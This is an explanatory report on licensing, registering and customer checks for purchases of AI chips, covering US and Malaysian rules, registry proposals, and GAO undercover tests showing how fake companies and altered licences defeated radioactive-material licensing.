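# Licensing and registering purchases of AI compute, and how forged licences and false buyers defeat the controls

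## What licences, registers and customer checks are meant to do

Controls on AI compute (computing power) are rules about who may buy, hold or rent the specialised chips on which companies train and run large AI systems. A government can require a licence before a sale, keep a register of who owns which chips, or require sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues and enforces export licences, released its first rule on them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised that rule a year later, gives the purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Some researchers and companies also want to require a licence for large amounts of compute wherever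 the buyer is.

All of these rules depend on facts that one party supplies and another has to check. The buyer must exist, the licence must be genuine, the chips must stay where the seller sent them, and the cloud customer must be who it claims to be.

### Why chips are a point of control

One chip would take far too long to do the arithmetic needed to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from the 2022 generation, performs about a thousand trillion operations a second at its peak. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. At peak speed, one H100 would need more than three thousand years for a run of that size, and twenty thousand would need about two months. Real runs take longer because chips work below their peak speed in practice. The chips must also be close together, because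 a large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which are cabled together to exchange results throughout the run.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. The paper also explains why a regulator might prefer to control chips rather than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, partly because of the power they use. By the paper's figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

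Few companies can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia has over 90 per cent of sales of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that most AI developers use), according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026). The launch price of each year's top Nvidia model rose by 22.7 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, put the price of the leading chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices 20,000 chips cost between $200 million and $800 million, so a regulator looking for buyers on that scale has few candidates to check. The high price also makes the chips worth smuggling, since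 each one is small enough to fit in a suitcase.

A developer probably could not avoid these controls by training on ordinary machines. The Asterisk essay estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take around 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month, and called the set-up infeasible. The laptops would cost $24 million, while the original training run likely cost $4 million to $12 million. Progress in algorithms is probably a more serious problem. Each year a given capability needs less compute, so a rule written for very large purchases covers fewer of the capabilities it was meant to control.

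### One server, from designer to user

Nvidia designs the H100 chip and TSMC fabricates it, and records are good at this stage of the supply chain. Manufacturers already tag each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. Nvidia knows what each chip can do, how many it has ordered and which company bought them directly, but it may not know who will eventually use them.

A server maker such as Dell buys the chips, mounts eight of them in a machine with ordinary processors and power supplies, and sells the machine. It can record which chips went into which server and who placed the order. If the order came from a reseller, the server maker knows only what the reseller says about the customer. The reseller deals with the buyer directly, so it knows who paid, where the machine was delivered and what the buyer declared about the end user, the party that will actually use the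 machine. Whether Nvidia receives any of this information depends on the contracts between the companies, or on a law that requires them to share it.

The server then goes into a data centre. The operator may own the server or may run a colocation business, which rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that most data-centre operators in Malaysia have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

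The cloud customer is at the end of the chain, renting the server over a network and possibly living on another continent. The cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much computing power each customer has used, as Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It can convert chip-hours into an estimate of total operations. Traffic patterns can help show whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' requests, because training mostly reads data stored on site, while answering requests needs constant internet traffic. The provider can learn what the model is for, and on whose behalf the customer is renting, only by asking. When Egan and Heim wrote, US law did not even require providers to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced AI compute.

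So the companies at one end of the supply chain know most about the chip and least about its use, and the reverse is true at the other end. Governments may know neither. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and had asked Washington for the names, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 is meant to connect the two ends by requiring exporters to obtain information about a foreign data centre's own customer checks, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

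### The unit of measurement

A rule about "large amounts" of compute needs a unit. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware export controls, quotes the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets normally count both already, so applying the 2 to a datasheet speed would give double the correct answer.

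For the H100, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives a way in. It puts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip of the same generation, at about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. Dividing 148 by 0.15 gives about 987 trillion operations a second for the H100, and so:

TPP = 987 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) allows a rough check. It relays an estimate that the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each. The eight-chip server comes to about 126,000 TPP. Licence applicants have to add up TPP too, because the US regulations, as they stood in August 2026 in CustomsMobile's copy, required them to state the total TPP of each item they wished to export.

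Two rules stop people from gaming or misreading the score. First, it must use the chip's speed on dense data. Nvidia's recent chips run faster when at least half the numbers in each group of four are zero, and a datasheet may advertise that higher speed. Second, the speed is multiplied by bit length, which evens out differences in precision. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, as Del Sozzo notes, so an H100 scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16.

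TPP is still a narrow measure because it counts only peak arithmetic. According to the figures in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has 20 per cent more memory and reads and writes that memory about 19 per cent faster. For work limited more by memory than by arithmetic, the two chips are much closer in performance than in TPP.

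### Permission, records and identity

A licence is official permission that a buyer or seller needs before a transaction can go ahead. The authority can refuse it, or grant it for a stated quantity, destination and use. The decision depends heavily on the authority's review policy. Under the 2023 revision of its export rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial, and applications for most other destinations that needed a licence with a presumption of approval.

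Registration means recording who bought or holds which chips, without requiring permission for the sale. The Asterisk essay sketches a version in which a government agency or an industry body would record each chip's number and owner, update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, and note when it broke or went out of service. Registers of cars and company shares work in much the same way. Keeping the entries accurate after the first sale is called tracking, and it is harder than recording that sale. Without it, the register would list only the first buyers. Tracking can rely on reports from resellers, on inspections, or on location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country or building its owner declared.

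Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. They require a seller or provider to establish who a customer is, who its beneficial owner is and what it will do with the product. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever name is on the order. Licensing officers and registrars both need these facts, and the seller is often the only one able to collect them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares cloud providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. It adds that there are far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks, so a regulator would have fewer firms to supervise.

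Governments and researchers want licences, registers and customer checks for two purposes. The first is to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general models. A government that knows who is using the most compute knows whom to ask about safety tests. These developers are mostly well-known firms, so a registered company name and a figure for compute used would give an official much of the information needed. The second purpose is to keep barred countries, and companies based there, from obtaining or using chips. Buyers trying to evade these restrictions have every reason to hide who they are, so a seller learns almost nothing from a company name.

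Egan and Heim proposed a single KYC scheme for cloud providers to serve both purposes. They argued that a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country, and that although a few chips in China would not matter much, separate small sales can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider, however, can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds, which they thought would also reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. Their reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the provider knows which of its customers are Chinese.

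Licensing large-scale compute at home is more contentious. Supporters want a government to be able to act before a dangerous model exists. Critics, as Sastry and colleagues report, expect such licences to shut out smaller competitors, concentrate power and invite regulatory capture, in which big companies steer the regulator. Registers are milder, but a database of who owns how much compute would be a valuable target for spies.

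Neither the United States nor Malaysia currently licenses ordinary domestic purchases of AI chips. US chip licences cover exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so an American company buying servers from an American reseller for its own data centre in Ohio doesn't need one. The 2023 executive order came closest by requiring companies to report the location and total power of large clusters, but this was registration, not licensing, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Malaysia's government is considering requiring data centres to disclose how many GPUs they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), and the minister has since said that the requirement will cover only chips under US export control. It is unclear whether any other country licenses domestic purchases. Sastry and colleagues treated such licensing as a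 proposal in 2024 and named no country that had adopted it, but they were giving examples of existing policy rather than surveying national laws.

### Four ways the controls fail

Suppose the eight-chip server needs an export licence. The controls on it can fail at four places, and each failure gets past checks that would stop one of the others.

A false application is made before the sale, either by a fictitious buyer or by a real one that gives false information about itself, the use or the destination. If the official believes it, the licence issued is genuine, and later examination of the document will find nothing wrong. Only checking the facts in the application can catch the deception. Front companies make this harder. A front company is legally registered and buys on behalf of someone it conceals, so a search of the company register confirms that it exists but does not show who owns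 it.

A forged licence may be invented outright or made by altering the terms of a real one, such as the quantity, so an official may never have made a decision about it. The seller sees the right letterhead and number, and ships. Even the most careful vetting of applicants does not help, because the forger never applied. The seller would have to compare the document with the issuing authority's own record.

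Diversion happens when a server reaches the declared buyer at the declared address and later goes to another user or another country. The licence was genuine, and the register was accurate on the day of delivery. Malaysia's minister is referring to this failure when he says that restricted chips must come in for domestic use and not for re-export. Detecting diversion requires checking where the server is some time after delivery, when the seller is no longer following it.

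A false cloud customer uses the server remotely from another country, without importing the chips. A person or company rents it under an invented identity, or under their real name for somebody the provider would have refused. An inspector who visited the data centre would find all eight chips in the right rack with the right serial numbers. The evidence is in the provider's records of who signed up, who pays, and who owns the company that pays.

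## Deciding which purchases to register or license

Anyone designing a licensing or registration scheme has to decide what to record, who must report it, how large a purchase must be for the rules to apply, and who keeps the data. Proposals and laws differ most on the minimum size. Some start at a single chip, while one American reporting requirement started at about 100,000 chips.

### Designs for a chip register

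Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues proposed an international chip registry in their 2024 report on computing power. Each chip would have a unique identifier, chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would regularly check the entries. The registry should then show how many chips each company and country owns at any time. Because every chip would have to be reported, a buyer could not avoid registration by splitting a large purchase into small ones.

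Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats a register as one part of a larger scheme, which is meant to let a government confirm that nobody has trained a model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep records of how training had produced the model, and inspectors could later compare the snapshots with those records. A developer could defeat these checks by collecting chips that the inspectors did not know about, so the inspectors would also have to track chips through the supply chain and know who owned them. The scheme excludes consumer devices.

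In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined a registration policy for the United States alone. A national register needs only a law or a regulation, so a government could start one without waiting for a treaty. But the government could no longer track a chip once it left the country, unless exporters and foreign buyers kept reporting.

Recent treaty proposals would require much more. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. Their draft would cap the size of training runs and require governments that signed to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it into declared facilities where monitors could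 check its use.

| Design | What goes on record | Who reports | Where it starts | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International registry (Sastry and colleagues) | Every transfer of an AI chip | Makers, sellers and resellers | One chip | An international registry |
| Training checks (Shavit) | Chip ownership, and evidence of training runs | Chip owners and the supply chain | Specialised AI chips, not consumer devices | Inspectors; developers keep their own training records |
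| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Location and use of chip clusters | Governments that sign | More than 16 H100s or equivalent | Governments and a treaty body |
| US executive order of 2023 | Location and total power of clusters | Companies that own them | 10^20 operations a second | US Commerce Department |

The executive order's threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, at the speed of 987 trillion operations a second calculated earlier. At $10,000 to $40,000 a chip, a cluster of that size costs $1 billion to $4 billion. The treaty's 16 chips cost $160,000 to $640,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

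Most of this difference comes from the purpose of each rule. A government that only wants to oversee frontier developers can set a high threshold. A cluster half the size named in the order could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three and a half weeks at peak speed, but the developer had to report the run separately. Keeping chips away from a barred buyer requires a threshold close to one chip, because a smuggler can assemble a large cluster from small purchases without any single seller noticing anything unusual.

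### Attempts to register purchases at home

American proposals for domestic registration have mostly put the duty on sellers and on the owners of large clusters. In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for dealing with extreme AI risks. Under it, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have had to report large acquisitions to an oversight body and vet their customers. A bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, followed in December 2024, but that Congress ended about two weeks later without voting on it.

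The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went further with a model bill, also in April 2024. It would have required anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported a high-performance AI chip to file a form with a new federal agency. Critics objected that a person could commit a crime over a single chip. Congress never took up the bill.

In September 2024, BIS proposed turning the executive order's reporting duty into a standing regulation. Companies would have reported quarterly on large clusters and training runs, but BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers renting enough compute to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

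None of these proposals would have let an official refuse an ordinary domestic purchase of chips. No bill to license such purchases appears to have reached a vote in Congress.

### From a worldwide licence to five countries

The US government has gone much further with exports. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, and to export a less powerful class to certain groups of countries, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Exceptions eased the requirement for favoured countries and small orders. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit for the small-order exception at 26.9 million TPP per customer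 per year, which is about 1,700 H100s.

The rule never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The replacement took eighteen months. During that time, sales to Chinese companies still needed a licence wherever the buyer was located, but sales to most other buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand did not.

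The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order. It is an interim final rule, so it has the force of law while the public comments on it. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

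The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five countries. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become regular top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened controls on China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

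WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licence requirement depends on the destination, not the planned use. The allowance for small orders ended when the AI Diffusion Rule did, so a Malaysian university buying one eight-chip server needs a licence, just as a data-centre company buying thousands does, unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies. BIS decides each application case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS could therefore refuse a reputable buyer because of its government's record.

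The rule exempts chips from its licence requirement if the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports under a new section of the regulations, 743.10. The rule therefore requires a licence for most buyers and registration for American ones, even when the product and country are the same. The exemption does not cover a separate licence requirement, in section 744.24, for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

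Law firms describe the rule's provision on the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement that exempts transactions involving only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), links the provision to a separate July 2026 rule on favourable treatment for the country, and says a licence is needed only to the extent that the July rule would otherwise require one. Both accounts can be correct if the July rule removed the Emirates from the groups of countries that already needed licences, which seems the most likely explanation. Either way, the terms are easier than for the five countries, because BIS starts from a presumption of approval.

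The rule's future is somewhat uncertain. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes that wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue it.

### Filling in one monthly report

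Suppose that Larkfield Servers, an invented company in Texas, sells 40 eight-chip H100 servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of Ternhill Cloud, an invented company in Ohio. The buyer's parent is American, so Larkfield needs no licence under the five-country requirement. It must report the sale by the first business day of the next month. For a sale on 12 January 2027, that is Monday 1 February. National Law Review lists the information required, and Larkfield's entries might look like this:

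| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | Larkfield Servers, Inc. (seller); Ternhill Cloud Sdn Bhd (recipient) |
| Their ultimate parents | Larkfield Servers, Inc., Texas; Ternhill Cloud, Inc., Ohio |
| Ultimate destination | Johor, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export control classification | 4A090.a |
| Product name and stock code | Eight-GPU H100 server, LF-8H |
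| TPP | 126,656 per server |
| Quantity | 40 |
| Transaction date | 12 January 2027 |

The classification is the code US regulations use for servers with the most powerful AI chips. Larkfield calculates the TPP entry by multiplying the H100's TPP of 15,832 by eight. The whole order comes to about 5.07 million TPP.

BIS learns from these short reports which American companies are building up computing power in Johor, how fast, and from which suppliers. Together with licence applications from everyone else, the reports should cover nearly all lawful new sales to the five countries.

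The list contains no serial numbers, however, and every server of that model has the same stock code. Suppose Ternhill's subsidiary already had 20 identical servers, bought in October 2026, before the rule took effect. In March 2027 a manager secretly sells ten of the new machines to a trader, who ships them to China. An official who visits in June with the report expects at least 40 servers and finds 50, so everything seems to be in order. If the report had listed serial numbers, the official would have found only 30 of the 40 machines it listed.

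Serial numbers would also make an inspection much quicker, because the official could check a random sample. If a share *f* of the listed chips has gone missing, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one of the missing ones with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, even if the list runs to tens of thousands. This does not work without identifiers, because the inspector has no list to sample from and an owner could show the same chip twice.

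If customs officers in another country seized one of the servers, BIS could still trace it, though more slowly, by asking Larkfield who had bought it, provided that Larkfield had kept the serial number. But BIS cannot tell from the reports alone that a chip is missing. Adding serial numbers to the reports would cost little, because server makers can already record them. BIS could make the change when it revises the interim rule.

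Serial numbers would not help with false entries in the other fields. Larkfield relies on its customer's word when it writes "None" under additional end users and when it names an American parent. The report also would not show who rents the servers once they are running.

### Malaysia's permit and its disclosure plan

Malaysia began by controlling chips that leave the country. In July 2025, its trade ministry started requiring a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or to ship them through Malaysia to another country. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which requires anyone who knows or suspects that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

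An honest exporter applies for the permit and a smuggler doesn't. To notice the smuggler, officials have to know how many chips should still be in the country:

expected stock = opening stock + imports − permitted exports − chips scrapped.

The permit provides only the figure for exports. The plan to make data centres disclose the GPUs they bring in would provide the figure for imports. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

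Power use is a sensible addition because it is harder to hide than a delivery. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, an H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server but not the cooling. A data centre that declared Ternhill's 320 new chips and nothing else would need about 400 kilowatts for them. If its computers drew two megawatts, the extra 1.6 megawatts could power nearly 1,300 undeclared H100s. Ordinary servers could equally account for the difference, so an inspector can use it only to decide where to look.

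As the minister has described it, the disclosure duty falls on data centres, so it would not cover a trader who imports servers, stores them in a warehouse and ships them on without running a data centre. Customs declarations would be a better source of import figures, because every lawful importer has to file them. Data-centre disclosures could then confirm that the chips arrived where the importer said they would.

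BIS will know from the monthly reports what suppliers say they sent, and Malaysia will know from the planned disclosures what data centres say they received. If Larkfield reports sending 40 servers and the data centre in Johor declares 30, one of them has made a mistake or is lying, but neither the US nor the Malaysian government can see the discrepancy alone. The reports and disclosures won't help much with diversion unless the two governments compare them.

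### Cost and privacy

Chip companies' complaints about cost have mainly concerned hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes a bill to put security mechanisms on exported chips, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection hardly applies to a register, which can use the serial numbers already on the chips. Once sellers have invoiced a sale, they have most of the information they need for a monthly report.

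Keeping a register up to date is more expensive, because every resale, repair and disposal needs an entry, and the later owners are more numerous and less organised than the chip makers. Licensing also delays the buyer, who has to wait for a decision. The added expense and delay are good reasons to require licences only where diversion is likely and to use registration elsewhere. The US rule does roughly that, although the nationality of the parent company is a crude way to decide which buyers to trust.

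Privacy is a more serious concern. A rival could use a list of chip purchases to work out which company is preparing a large training run, and a foreign government could use it to choose targets for theft or sabotage. A national agency can reduce the risk by keeping names confidential and publishing only totals. BIS has long handled commercial secrets in export licence applications, which US law generally protects from public release. Shavit's scheme also limits exposure by leaving the details of training with the developer until an inspector needs them.

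Confidentiality is a harder problem for an international registry, because its members include the governments from which companies most want to hide their plans. The treaty's supporters intend that exposure, since the United States and China would each want proof of what compute the other had. Without a treaty, a company asked to report to such a body would have good reason to object.

### Ghost chips

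A registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of Sastry and colleagues' report. A chip could become one if a seller never reported it, or if its owner declared it broken and then sold it. Others might come from a manufacturer outside the system, such as China's Huawei, which already makes its own Ascend AI chips. BIS cannot make Huawei report its sales. However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could break US export law.

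The small number of manufacturers makes it harder to keep chips from Nvidia and its main competitors out of the registry. An auditor can compare the registry with TSMC's production totals and each designer's sales, and if a factory or designer had left out a large batch, the figures would not match. Owners could more easily get away with falsely reporting that a chip had broken. The registry could ask for the broken chip back, or for proof from whoever destroyed it, and could investigate owners whose chips fail unusually often.

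The size of the black market also depends on how strict the rules are for buyers. A company that only has to give its name has little reason to pay extra for an unregistered chip, while one that would be refused a licence has a strong reason to do so. Chinese companies already faced such refusals before any registry existed, so there would be unregistered chips in any case, and a registry would at least give investigators a list to check them against.

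### Chips sold before the register began

When a new register opens, the government doesn't know exactly how many chips are already in the country. If it estimates that there are 50,000 H100s, with a margin of error of 10 per cent, it could be off by 5,000 chips, more than six times the number that triggers the new US remote-access control. A smuggler could remove several hundred older chips without changing any official figure. Ternhill's 20 old servers caused the same problem on a small scale.

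The new US rule covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them, so it applies to some older chips. For example, selling a server bought in 2025 to another company in Malaysia requires a licence, or a monthly report if the buyer is American. Servers already on their way when the rule came out can still arrive on the old terms if delivery is complete within 30 days (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chips that stay with their owner need not appear in licence records or monthly reports.

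Old chips lose their importance more slowly than their TPP figures suggest. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832 TPP against 54,000 for the later B300, so 10,000 H100s equal about 2,900 B300s in TPP. But those 10,000 H100s could still finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months at peak speed. Better algorithms also keep old hardware useful.

A government that does not want to wait could order owners to declare their existing chips by a fixed date, and forbid the resale of any chip they left out. Officials could check the declarations against sales records from Nvidia and the server makers. Chips that passed through several resellers would be the hardest to find this way, and they are also the most likely to have been diverted.

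## Vetting applicants: what undercover tests of licensing found

A licensing official has to judge from an application whether the buyer is real and will use the goods as it claims. The best direct evidence on how well officials do this comes from two covert tests of US licensing for radioactive materials. To find out whether the controls worked, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, applied for licences on behalf of companies it had invented. It reported the results in 2007 and 2016.

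Hospitals, builders and oil companies use radioactive material in sealed capsules, and officials fear that terrorists could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state regulator that has taken over the NRC's licensing work. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. For americium-241, which is common in industrial gauges, category 3 starts at 1.6 curies (a unit of radioactivity) and category 2 at 16. In 2007, applicants for category 1 or 2 quantities faced much closer checks than applicants for smaller amounts.

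### The 2007 test

In 2003 GAO recommended that the NRC verify how an applicant would use radioactive material before the applicant could buy any. The NRC took more than three years to issue new guidance. *Nuclear Security*, the testimony Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) gave to the Senate for GAO, describes the guidance's 12 screening checks, which included searching the web for the company and asking the state whether it was registered. Examiners could skip all 12 checks if they saw nothing suspicious.

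To test this guidance, GAO investigators incorporated two companies in autumn 2006. In February 2007 they mailed nearly identical applications, one to the NRC for a company in West Virginia and the other to Maryland, which does its own licensing. The companies asked to buy gauges that builders use to check soil and asphalt. One investigator posed as the company president and another as its radiation safety officer. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Dirty Bomb Vulnerabilities* (2007), the companies had no capital, website, premises or employees, and the "headquarters" to which the NRC wrote was a box at a UPS shop.

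An NRC examiner phoned nine days later about gaps in the form. Among other things, he wanted the company to certify that it would bring the gauges back to its office before taking them to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction sites, but the investigators faxed the certificate. The NRC issued a genuine licence 28 days after the application, without visiting the company or meeting anyone from it. Apart from a training course for radiation safety officers, the investigators had found everything they needed on the NRC's website, and the NRC's guidance included model answers.

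Maryland's examiner phoned after ten days and told GAO's investigators that she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a licence. GAO had no facilities to show her, so it withdrew the application, citing financial problems, before any Maryland official had discovered that the company was fake. Maryland's policy was to visit all new applicants, and the whole process would have taken about seven months.

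The NRC licence allowed the West Virginia company to buy up to five gauges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. GAO altered a copy to remove the limit, faxed it to two suppliers and found that it could buy as many as 45. Both suppliers agreed to ship, and one offered twice as many gauges as GAO had asked for, with a volume discount. In a statement to the Senate, the NRC (2007) put the price at about $5,000 each, so 45 would have cost about $225,000. GAO did not buy the gauges, but 45 of them would have held enough americium to reach the bottom of category 3.

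One supplier's representative told GAO that his company looked for the front page of a customer's licence and compared the order with the limit shown on it. The company did not ask the NRC whether the copy was accurate. The comparison was useless because GAO had supplied both the order and the limit.

Edward McGaffigan, a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that an order for 45 gauges from an unknown company should have made the suppliers suspicious. The suppliers thought the NRC should vouch for its own licences. Both complaints are fair, but at the time the suppliers had no quick way to look up a licence.

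### The NRC's first reforms

GAO told the NRC about the test on 1 June 2007. The NRC stopped issuing new licences within a day, and on 12 June it introduced interim guidance requiring officials to visit new applicants or call them in for a meeting. It also promised to review some existing licences to check that the holders were legitimate. McGaffigan told the Los Angeles Times that the NRC had fixed the problem.

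GAO's investigators disagreed. John Cooney, who had dealt with the NRC examiner by phone, told the Senate he was confident he could have got through a meeting too. The examiner had cared more about how he filled in the form than about whether he had a genuine use for the gauges. His colleague Gregory Kutz called a site visit the "gold standard".

The NRC also thought GAO was exaggerating the danger, and in a press statement it compared the radiation from a bomb made with these gauges to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach (NRC, 2007). It had sensibly concentrated its staff on the most dangerous materials first. But it categorized each application separately, so a buyer could collect small quantities until they added up to a dangerous one.

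In March 2008, an independent panel identified another weakness (*Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials*, Government Executive, 2008). The NRC had published every step it would take, so GAO knew them all in advance. The panel recommended removing information that would help a dishonest applicant.

The NRC made its most important changes in September 2008, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). Until then, officials were supposed to presume that applicants were honest. The NRC suspended that presumption and told its staff to visit every unknown applicant before issuing a licence, using a 14-point checklist. The visitor had to ask about the applicant's business, building, radiation safety and staff qualifications. State regulators had to follow the same policy from March 2009.

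### The 2016 test

GAO tested the reforms in 2015 and published the results in July 2016. It invented three companies and applied for licences from an NRC regional office and two state regulators. This time it rented an empty unit for each company, for officials to visit. Each application was for a single americium source of 16 curies for surveying oil and gas wells, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. That was just small enough to stay in category 3. GAO left the units bare to test whether the officials would notice.

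Two of the three regulators refused a licence. One asked detailed questions about the company's past business, which the investigators struggled to answer, and asked for a state business licence, which they did not have. The day after the visit, its officials reported that they could not verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which GAO had made up.

The other wanted to see a working business, with a secure container for the source and safety signs on the walls. It also found that the drawings in the application did not match the building, and asked how the company would get the source to its truck when the unit had no garage door. These were good checks, but they also showed GAO what to fix, and an impostor with more money could have fitted out the unit and tried again.

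At the third unit, a state official accepted the company's promises to build the facilities, hire staff and set up secure storage later, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The state's regulator had used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and the NRC had rated it satisfactory in every area at its last review. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under closer NRC supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. In this small test, neither a detailed form nor a good rating predicted which official would check properly.

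GAO then used the genuine licence to order one source. It altered the manufacturer and model number on a copy and used that to order another source from a different supplier. Both suppliers were ready to deliver, which would have given GAO 32 curies, well into category 2. Each supplier saw a licence for one source and an order for one source, so GAO did not need to alter the quantity.

After GAO revealed the test in October 2015, the state revoked the licence and warned suppliers. The state's inquiry found that the official had not followed all of its procedures. Duncan White, a senior health physicist at the NRC, wrote on the day GAO published its report that the NRC and the states had retrained all their licensing and inspection staff by December. Regulators also reviewed how they conducted visits.

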